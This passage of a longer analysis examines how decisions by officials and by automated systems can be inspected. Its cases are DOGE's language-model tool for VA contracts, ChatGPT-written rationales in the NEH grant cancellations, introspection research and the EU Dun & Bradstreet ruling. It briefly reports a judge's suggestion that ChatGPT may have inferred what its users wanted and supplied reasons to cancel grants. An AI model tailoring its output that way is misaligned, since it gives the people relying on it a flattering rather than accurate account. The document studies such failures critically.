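These experiments require the exact prompt and the same version of the model, and those that examine the model's internals also require its weights. With an open-weight model, the office or the claimant's expert could run them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so the claimant would have to rely on the developer to examine its own product. The subpostmasters were in a similar position when Fujitsu answered their complaints.

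## Prompts and outputs made public: language models in US contract and grant cancellations

In two American cases from 2025, outsiders obtained the prompts that government staff had given a language model, along with many of its answers. Both cases involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit President Trump created that January and the businessman Elon Musk ran at the time. In February, Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants in consultation with DOGE staff, in order to cut spending and advance his policies.

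### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, had about 76,000 contracts to review. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined DOGE's work there on 17 March 2025. By the next day he had a first version of a tool that used a language model to pick out "munchable" contracts, his label for those the VA could cancel.

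He put a version of the code on a public website later that month. But the VA did not disclose how prominent a role AI had in choosing contracts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In June 2025 the newsroom ProPublica published an investigation based on the code and the list of flagged contracts, which it had obtained from a source.

The tool worked in two passes, according to ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts. In the first, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable". Both times it received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which would be five pages of a 60-page contract with 500 words per page. Newer models could have processed far more, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

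The first pass got many contract values wrong. The model listed around 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes had an outdated version of the contract and sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. Anyone who sorted the column should have noticed that more than a thousand values were identical, and the correct values were in a public database. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

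The errors in the second pass were harder to correct because the criteria were vague. The prompt told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag "soft services", diversity programmes and work that VA staff could easily do. It also raised the question of whether prices were reasonable but included no prices for comparison. It didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain how the VA operates.

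Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the opening of the prompt, which exempts healthcare IT infrastructure "directly supporting patient care". Yet the model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. Its output described one as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and as work that staff could probably do in-house. Staff who arrange veterans' treatment presumably need the internet, and the prompt did not define how many layers were too many. The model also had no information about whether the VA had staff to take over the work. Lavingia himself pointed out that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from recruiting.

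In another case, the model marked every field "not found" but still called the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. The rationale is useful to an inspector because it shows that the model treated missing information as a reason to cancel.

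The prompt also contained evidence of how DOGE had revised it. ProPublica found that the only clarifications made in response to earlier mistakes dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one section had probably been added after a DOGE colleague complained that the tool was not "aggressive enough". Someone reading the output for a single contract could not have discovered that all these corrections were meant to make the tool flag more contracts.

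### What VA officials did with the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. That doesn't prove the tool caused the cancellations, because officials may have had other reasons.

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before the department cancelled or reduced them. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia said that he only handed over a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that no contract was terminated without human review. He said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output.

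The number of cancellations gives this account some support. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, so even if all of them came from the list, some 1,400 flagged contracts had not been cancelled by then. A rough list can be a reasonable start on 76,000 contracts if somebody then reads the flagged ones. It is therefore doubtful that these were automated decisions in the sense that officials normally followed the system's output.

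But outsiders could not check how carefully anyone had read them. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions, and Democrats in Congress had asked for details of the cancelled contracts without success. Before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given staff only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. It is unclear whether staff had more time or space after he arrived. Contractors who saw the code online wrote to Lavingia to ask why they had lost their contracts. He could explain why the tool would flag a contract, but any written reasons for cancelling it were in the VA's files.

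### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Much more became public about DOGE's work at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and education in subjects such as history and literature. Scholars' and writers' organisations sued after more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, were cancelled in April 2025. The fullest account is the *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in New York issued on 7 May.

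Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), among other things. NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" by how closely they related to these subjects, then gave the ratings to two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

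Fox used ChatGPT to look for further grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". One court exhibit is a spreadsheet of 1,162 grant descriptions that he submitted with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", according to a list published by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs (ACLS, 2026). Fox asked for answers of fewer than 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and gave a brief explanation. He copied the answers into the lists he prepared for the agency, with the explanations under the heading "DEI Rationale".

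Fox testified that he hadn't defined DEI for ChatGPT and didn't know how it interpreted the term. NextShark's *DOGE’s ChatGPT-driven grant cuts put Asian American history at risk* reports that he also failed to define DEI when the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him. According to The Advocate, he said that an executive order against DEI spending "was the lens" for his review.

The words "at all" made a yes answer very likely, since most research about people has some connection with diversity. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and for an anthology of Soviet Jewish fiction about the Holocaust. It also linked DEI to a project to digitise a medical library's flap books, which have paper parts that readers can lift, because the project would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

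McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. This is possible, but the short rationales can't establish it, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Researchers could test this by rerunning the descriptions through the same version of ChatGPT, with a definition of DEI added to the prompt and the words "at all" removed.

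### The record of one grant

One of the 1,162 descriptions was for "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980.

| Prompt | Output and rationale | Question for a reviewing court |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", with a short description of the project | Yes, because the industry "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", which affected waste management and infrastructure codes | Did an official with the power to end this grant decide to do so, on a ground that the law allows? |

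The rationale is a fair summary of the project but gives no reason to connect it with DEI. Even a better rationale would not have answered the court's question. The NEH's founding statute allows the agency's chair to impose certain consequences if a recipient substantially fails to fulfil a grant's purposes. The statute also directs the agency to support work that reflects the country's diversity, so a connection with diversity could be a reason to fund a project.

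A federal regulation lets agencies end grants that no longer fit their priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". McMahon held that the regulation gave DOGE no power to cancel grants. Fox and Cavanaugh had not checked whether recipients were complying with the terms of their grants, and Cavanaugh testified that they hadn't read the applications. Nobody had found that a particular recipient had failed to comply, so the spreadsheets could not contain such a finding.

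Even this unusually full record leaves some doubt about the prompt. The answer about plastics is about 175 characters long and begins with "This description". According to ACLS, the prompt limited answers to 120 characters and included an instruction not to use that phrase. Either ChatGPT did not follow both instructions or Fox used more than one version of the prompt.

### Rationales mistaken for an official's reasons

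Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a grant if its rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. He treated the rationales as DOGE's reasons and argued with them. He could have asked a human author what it meant to say that the flap books promoted "inclusivity", but ChatGPT had written that rationale. When lawyers later showed him several of the rationales, he agreed that they didn't support treating the grants as DEI.

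The termination letters gave recipients different reasons. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that the agency was redirecting money to the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. A recipient who wanted to dispute the breach could not tell from the letter which term she was accused of breaking.

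### Documents the government left out

The government at first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. The documents did not show how DOGE had chosen the grants, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025, Judge McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched in good faith.

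The additional evidence changed the case. In 2025, before the plaintiffs had seen it, McMahon was not persuaded that they were likely to prove DOGE acted without legal authority. In 2026 she ruled for them on that point.

The testimony mattered as well as the documents. On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. The email was authentic, but it took questioning Cavanaugh to learn that it was misleading. ProPublica could not require VA officials to answer questions, so it could examine the contract tool closely but learned much less about the review that followed.

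According to NextShark, the government asked McMahon to have videos of the testimony taken down after they spread online, saying that Fox in particular had faced harassment and death threats. The plaintiffs could have published the prompts and spreadsheets without the videos.

### Who cancelled the grants

The government argued that the cancellations lawfully carried out the President's orders and that McDonald had made the final decision. McDonald also testified that he was "the final decider", but in his email of 1 April he had told Fox, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation to spare some grants. DOGE staff drafted and sent the letters, and McDonald testified that he had not typed his name at the bottom. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions and had no authority to do so. She also held that the cancellations violated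 the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection.

The government also argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", as WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports. She was right to reject this defence, because Fox chose the question, decided how much ChatGPT would read about each project and put its answers, each a yes or no with an accompanying sentence, into the lists.

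ChatGPT's answers may have made little difference to which grants were cancelled. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and only about 40 from the Biden administration survived, so roughly 97% were to be cancelled. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". His deputy at the time, Adam Wolfson, testified that DOGE also wanted to cancel grants that had nothing to do with DEI but didn't fit the new administration's priorities. If a grant would have been cancelled whatever ChatGPT answered, ChatGPT's rationale doesn't explain the cancellation, even if it describes the project accurately.

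McMahon did not decide whether the process was also arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on how agencies make and justify decisions. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether an agency may adopt reasons written by a language model if the official with legal authority reads and approves them. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

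## Whether people's decisions are easier to inspect than machines'

The lawyers in the humanities grants case learned some of the most important facts by questioning Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath, which they could not have done with a fraud model. But witnesses can lie, and even an honest official can be wrong about why he made a decision. If that happens often, a model that investigators can rerun may give them better evidence than an official's memory.

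### The case for machines

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. An employer who turns women away can hide his reasons, or may not know that gender influenced him. With an algorithm, an investigator can look up which outcome the designers chose to predict, examine the data they used, and change one fact about a candidate to see whether the result changes.

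Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between the "screener", a program that scores people, and the "trainer", a program that uses past data to produce the screener. The people who build the system choose the outcome to predict, the possible inputs and the past cases, so most of their bias can enter through the trainer. An investigator who has both programs can try to work out how much each cause contributes to a gap between two groups.

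Suppose a benefit office refers 120 of every 1,000 women for investigation and 80 of every 1,000 men. If a model chose them, an expert can confirm that gender is not an input, then check what the designers trained the model to predict. She finds that they chose any overpayment, including honest mistakes on childcare forms, which mostly women fill in. When she retrains the model to predict only deliberate fraud, the gap falls from 40 per 1,000 to 25. When she also removes caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, it falls to 10. Each change removes 15, although the split might differ if she made them in the other order. The last 10 may reflect a real difference in fraud, or past investigators may have examined women's cases more closely, and retraining the model on the same records can't show which.

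If officers had chosen the cases themselves, the expert would have nothing to retrain. Researchers can still test how people decide. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for bias, and a researcher can send officials invented files that differ only in the claimant's name. Kleinberg and colleagues make the broader claim that nobody can scrutinise a person's construction or experiment with a person's behaviour, but the second part is too strong given such tests. A researcher can't, however, have the same officer decide the same file again as if for the first time, because the officer may remember it.

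Kleinberg and colleagues also say that it is mathematically impossible to determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code, so someone has to run it. This is true of programs in general, but reading the code is enough to predict the result of a short eligibility rule like the one in the BOSCO example.

Their argument depends on access, so they want the law to require organisations to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Rotterdam's accidental release lacked the results of past investigations, so the journalists could rerun the screener but could not retrain it to predict something else. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) likewise argues that people often overstate technical opacity, and that organisations routinely excuse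 deliberate opacity by citing trade secrets or the risk of gaming.

*Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), a later article by the same four researchers, stresses that algorithms require more specificity than is usually possible in human decisions. An office that builds a fraud model has to define fraud in a form that can be used to train it, whereas officers who judge cases themselves can each work for years with a different idea of what looks suspicious.

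### People's explanations of their own choices

Much of the case against trusting people's accounts of their own decisions goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier research and described a series of small experiments of their own. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

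In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the relevant pair raised the average share who gave the expected answer, in this case Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Such explanations may have been right for about half of those who gave an expected answer, since around 10% of students would have given it anyway. The experiment shows that the word pairs affected the group, but not which students they affected.

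People also reported influences that had no effect. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating they gave.

An experiment with a college teacher comes closer to official work. Some students saw him being friendly in an interview, and others saw him being cold and intolerant. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. They then said that these traits had made them dislike him, although their dislike had actually made the traits seem irritating. An official who dislikes a claimant might similarly report that gaps in her story made him distrust her, even though he looked for gaps because he already distrusted her.

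Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their judgments from ideas about what would plausibly affect anyone, rather than observing those causes. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. The experiments don't show that people can never be accurate, and the researchers had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

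The cue tests on language models have much the same design. The percentages from the two kinds of test aren't comparable, though, because a professor's opinion printed in a question is far easier to notice than a stocking's position.

### Defending a choice that somebody else swapped

In a Swedish experiment, people explained choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

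Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported afterwards. They did not notice more often when the two faces were less alike. Independent raters found the reasons participants gave for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for real choices. Some reasons could only have come from the wrong photograph. For example, one participant who had picked a blonde woman claimed to have chosen her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when a participant praised the woman's smile although the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

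*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports a similar effect with jam and tea, where people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

On a more charitable reading, a participant who receives the other face comes to prefer it, and her reasons accurately describe that new preference. But they still don't explain her original choice, which is what a reviewing body would want to know. Choosing between faces or jams has no consequences and no agreed criteria, so the experiments are weak evidence about a caseworker who has a manual and a file. They give more reason to worry about an official who must defend an old refusal from the file alone, because she could sincerely give reasons for a decision that a colleague made. Reasons written down at the time of the decision would at least protect against that.

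### Better questions and better conditions

Some of these failures may be due to the questions people were asked. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 people. After some swaps, the interviewer asked as usual why they had chosen that face. After others, she left the photograph face down and spent up to 45 minutes helping the person recall the moment of choosing. She asked what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but never why they had chosen that face. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews and 33% after the usual question.

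The improvement is large, but most of it came in later questioning, in some cases only after the researchers had revealed the trick. When people turned the photograph over, they noticed 32% of the swaps, compared with 10% in the ordinary condition. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the recordings to make sure she had not hinted at what the faces looked like.

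The order of events may matter as much as the style of questioning. In the guided interviews, people recalled the original face before they saw the wrong one, while the others had to explain their choice with the wrong face in front of them. Noticing a swap also shows only that someone remembers which face she chose, and she could still be wrong about why she chose it.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), tested how accurately people report what influenced their choices. In five studies with 1,144 participants, some people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as size and traffic noise. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation,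 where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

Around half the people in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded. Participants were also more accurate than observers who saw all their choices and had a financial incentive to be accurate. This suggests that participants were not simply inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

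These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the attributes of the homes were in plain view and obviously relevant, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate under those conditions. A fraud officer may therefore be right when she says she cares more about undeclared income than about changes of address. She is less likely to notice that she is stricter with foreign names or with the last file of the day. A claimant who suspects discrimination needs to know about these less noticeable influences.

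Morris and colleagues could check people's reports only because they had a record of 100 choices and everything each person saw. Logs can make officials easier to inspect too. With a good log, an authority could estimate how much weight an officer gave each factor in her last few hundred referrals and compare the results with her own description.

### Why officials seem easier to understand

People tend to overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports an experiment in which online participants rated how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among participants who had to explain the process in detail before rating it, the averages were 3.22 and 3.03, so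 most of the gap disappeared. Experiments on recruiters assessing video interviews and radiologists reading scans showed the same pattern. Each of the three experiments had about 400 participants.

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this partly to projection. People imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it in much the same way, but they do this less with an algorithm. To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending and told others that people find it very difficult. Those who were told it was easy lost an average of 1.38 points of confidence in their understanding of the judge once they had to explain the process. Those who were told it was difficult started out less confident and lost only 0.48 points. What participants were told made no significant difference for the algorithm.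 In another experiment, participants became less overconfident about how well they understood a radiologist after describing how they differed from one.

The ratings measure perceived rather than actual understanding. Participants who had to explain the process still rated their understanding of recruiters higher than that of algorithms, at 3.74 against 2.94, and they may in fact have understood recruiters better. But the experiments help explain why a claimant might accept "the officer found your file suspicious" and object to "the model gave you 0.71", even though she can't learn from either statement what was wrong.

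### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

If people are this opaque, it may be unfair to demand more of machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. An official can justify a refusal by citing facts and aims, without describing the activity in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithmic decisions at a similar level, and draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by beliefs and goals instead of mechanisms. Such an explanation of the fraud model might be that it treats frequent moves as a sign of fraud and is trying to find overpayments.

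This level of explanation is often right for a claimant, because she could dispute it but could do nothing with a printout of 500 decision trees. Zerilli and colleagues are also right that a strict rule can backfire. If Amsterdam had to reject every model whose workings nobody could describe, it might fall back on caseworkers, whom it had found to be biased and whose judgments nobody can fully describe either.

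Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency from machines. He is concerned with what the hidden processes might do. He argues that people's hidden processes are stable, similar from one person to the next and relatively safe, because they evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. His extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would choose to do, however opaque her thinking. His more ordinary worry is that AI will produce new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them.

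The paper clip example has little bearing on a benefit model that can only output a score. The worry about discrimination is more relevant, and Amsterdam's experience gives it some support, since the direction of the model's bias reversed between the first test and the pilot. But Hill exaggerates how uniform people are. Two officers can disagree about the same file, while a fixed fraud model gives it the same score every time. He also cites mathematical results on the impossibility of algorithmic fairness. Those limits apply to any imperfect prediction about groups that differ, including an official's, so they don't show that machines are unfair in a new way.

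Uniformity can itself justify a higher standard because, as the BOSCO case showed, a program repeats its mistake in every similar case.

Malfunctions are another reason, because explaining a system by its goals makes sense only if it is doing roughly what its designers intended. In the invented Horizon branch, the software had stored one deposit twice. Somebody had to look at how it handled transactions to find the error, since no account of what it was "trying" to do would have revealed it. Officials make mistakes too, but a colleague can usually find them by reading the file, without knowing how the official's brain works.

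People also have a claim to privacy that machines lack. A court can demand an official's emails about a case, but it shouldn't be able to search her diary for signs of prejudice or order her to have a brain scan. Inspecting a model's weights doesn't violate the model's privacy, although the records used to train it need protection.

The double-standard argument also holds only if the transparency people offer is good enough. Societies may have accepted it mainly because they had no way to get more. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right that machines are easier to examine, that is a reason to require more transparency from machines, just as a tax office expects better records from a company with accounting software than from a market stall. It may also be a reason to require more from people, as Amsterdam did when it tested its caseworkers.

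### Whether anyone considered the claimant

A claimant may be owed more than transparency. When an official has discretion over something as important as her income, she can reasonably expect somebody to consider her situation and decide on the facts that matter. This is sometimes known as due consideration, and disclosure alone doesn't provide it. Suppose the woman in the housing benefit example moved three times to escape a violent partner. If the office gives her the model's weights, she learns that her moves added 0.40 to *z*, but still nobody has considered why she moved.

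In the grants case, the disclosure showed that Cavanaugh and Fox had not read the applications, but it could not make up for that failure.

A defender of automation can correctly reply that many officials don't consider people properly either. The officer who clicked after eleven seconds probably didn't. But this shows only that she may have failed in the same duty, not that the claimant had no right to expect more.

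A harder objection to answer is that a claimant may care more about getting the right result. If a model wrongly stopped payments half as often as officers did, many people would prefer it, even if nobody read their letters. But an office can sometimes do both, by letting the model select cases and requiring an officer to hear the claimant before payments stop. This takes staff time, and it works only if the officer has the authority to overrule the model's score.

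How much consideration a case needs also depends on the law. Spain's regulations specify exactly which households get the electricity discount, so there is usually nothing left to weigh once the facts are right. A correct version of BOSCO could apply the rule mechanically without wronging anyone. Deciding whether someone's moves look suspicious requires much more judgment. A language model could at least process her letter about the violence and mention it in its reasoning, but the mention would not prove that the letter had affected the recommendation.

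### What institutions use in place of introspection

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) accepts that human decisions are opaque too, but points out that people have worked hard to devise systems to deal with this. Many of these systems do not require officials to understand how they reached their own decisions.

A duty to give reasons is useful even when the official thinks of the reasons after deciding. Once she writes that a claimant's income is over the limit, the claimant can check the figure and a court can check the limit. The reasons also make it awkward to treat the next person with the same income differently. The duty mainly tests the justification and does much less to expose a hidden motive, because a prejudiced official can usually find a respectable reason.

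A program with hand-written rules can easily meet the duty to give reasons. BOSCO gave none, but it could have printed the condition that the applicant failed. A learned model's score is not a legal ground, so an official has to supply one from the facts of the case. A language model can write text that reads like a statement of reasons, but the text doesn't commit the agency until an official with authority adopts it. An official who adopts it without checking, as DOGE staff did with many of ChatGPT's rationales, meets the duty only in form.

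Cross-examination doesn't depend on introspection either, because a lawyer compares what a witness says with emails, earlier statements and other people's testimony, and the witness risks punishment for lying. That is how the plaintiffs learned that the White House "pressure" in Fox's email was a tactic. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) says that affidavits, testimony and tests for bias can all help examine human decision-makers, but that using them almost certainly costs more than examining a decision model. The comparison assumes that the organisation hands over the model, but Civio spent seven years in a dispute over one program's code.

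A language model can also answer questions about an earlier decision, but this is not much like cross-examination. The model faces no penalty for a false answer. In a new session it has no memory of the decision, and if someone pastes in the record, it can only interpret the document much as an outsider would. If an office pasted in a refusal that the model never produced and asked for the reasons, as Johansson and colleagues did with the faces, it might well get a confident defence. Rerunning the original prompt with one fact changed is a better way to question the model. The lawyer can reserve cross-examination for the people who wrote the prompt, chose the threshold or knew about the faults.

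An appeal avoids the problem of motives because the second decision-maker looks at the case afresh and need not know why the first one decided as they did. This protection works just as well against an automated decision, as long as the appeal does not go back to the same system. Rerunning the fraud model will produce the same 0.71, and an officer who normally defers to the score would add little protection. As with BOSCO's refusals, the claimant also has to suspect a mistake before she can appeal.

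A successful appeal against a program's decision can help more people than one against an official's, because the agency can search the log for everyone affected by the same error. But somebody has to order that search, and the person who won the appeal usually has no reason to ask for it.

Personal responsibility is the hardest of these protections to transfer to machines. An official who may lose her job has a reason to be careful before anyone asks for an explanation. Sanctions can't deter a fraud model, so the law has to hold people responsible for it. Australian drafting guidance does this by naming an office-holder, who may never have seen the case. Naming her can still be worthwhile if she can switch the system off and is sent its error rates. Without that power or information, naming her gives the claimant someone to sue but does little to prevent the next mistake. Responsibility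 can also become unclear when an agency depends on its supplier, as when the Post Office relied on Fujitsu's assurances about Horizon.

### Four kinds of decision-maker compared

| | Human official | Rule-based program | Learned model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do the records contain? | The file, the result and any reasons she wrote down | Inputs, result and version; the code contains the rule | Inputs, score and version; the model file contains the learned pattern | Prompt, output and any written reasoning, if the agency kept them |
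| Can someone rerun the decision? | No, because she may remember it; invented files can test how officials decide in general | Yes, with the old code and the same data | Yes, with the old model file and the same inputs | Yes, while that version is available, but usually many times because answers vary |
| Is its own account faithful? | Often for factors she weighed deliberately, less often for influences she did not notice | Yes, if it correctly reports the conditions it applied | It usually gives none; experts can calculate one from the model | Sometimes, but it may omit something that changed the answer |
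| Can someone question it? | Yes, under oath and against other evidence | Only by changing the inputs or reading the code | Only by changing the inputs or retraining it | Yes, but its answers are new text and not testimony; altered prompts are a better test |
| Who answers for it? | The official and her agency | The agency and whoever approved the rule | The agency and whoever chose the data, the outcome and the threshold | The agency and whoever wrote the prompt or adopted the output |

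Many decisions are made partly by a machine and partly by a person. In the housing benefit example, rerunning the model can show what produced the flag, but not why the officer accepted it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that proper records show exactly where people overrode an algorithm. If the officer has accepted 99 of her last 100 flags, she may be deferring to the model, or the flags may have been good. To find out which, the office could add a few invented claims to her queue, each with a high score and a file that gives a clear innocent explanation for it, and see whether she refers them.

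## The European right to an explanation: the Dun and Bradstreet judgment

People in the European Union who can't rerun a model or question its designers still have a legal right to an explanation when an automated decision seriously affects them. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025 by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, defines what they are entitled to. The dispute was between a customer and a private credit agency, but the law the court interpreted, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also applies to public authorities.

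### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the court calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked. D&B challenged the order, claiming that its method was a trade secret and that it didn't have to tell her anything more.

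D&B had sent CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not understand from this how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but D&B sent nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that D&B had done enough, so CK went to court again.

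CK had an unusually good reason to doubt D&B's account. D&B told her that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month. D&B may have given the company a different profile from the one it showed her. She could notice the contradiction only because she already knew the outcome. If D&B had sent her a low score with a false account of the weighting, she would have seen nothing wrong in the letter.

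The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, and the value it had given CK for each factor. It also included the ranges within which different data receive the same value (for example, everyone aged 25 to 34 might get the same number of points). The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

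### What the company must explain

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars had disagreed about what this meant. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. In Dun and Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that people do have "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

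CK can therefore require D&B to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to obtain the result. The court did not define "procedure" and "principles" separately, but for a credit score they would presumably cover which data D&B used, how it converted them into points and how it interpreted the total. The words "actually applied" rule out a general description of a method that D&B did not use in her case. If the Vienna court finds that the phone company relied on a different profile, D&B must explain how it produced that profile and why the result differed from the one it gave CK.

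The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Sending only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because most customers could make little use of either. But D&B can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for explaining nothing. CK must at least be able to understand which of her personal data D&B used.

The Court of Justice suggested that, for a credit profile like hers, it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The court presented this as one option and left the Vienna court to decide what D&B must send her.

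The judgment is less helpful on how CK could check the explanation. In his advisory opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court's advocate general, Richard de la Tour (2024), wanted her to be able to verify "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the criteria and the result, and thought the explanation should describe how D&B weighted its criteria. The court followed much of his reasoning but included neither point in its ruling. On accuracy, it referred mainly to her separate right to see the personal data behind the decision. That right lets her find errors in the data, such as a wrong date of birth, but doesn't let her check whether D&B's account of how it used the data is true.

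The Court of Justice held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access to trade secrets as a general rule, but the Court of Justice held that a country cannot decide the result in advance.

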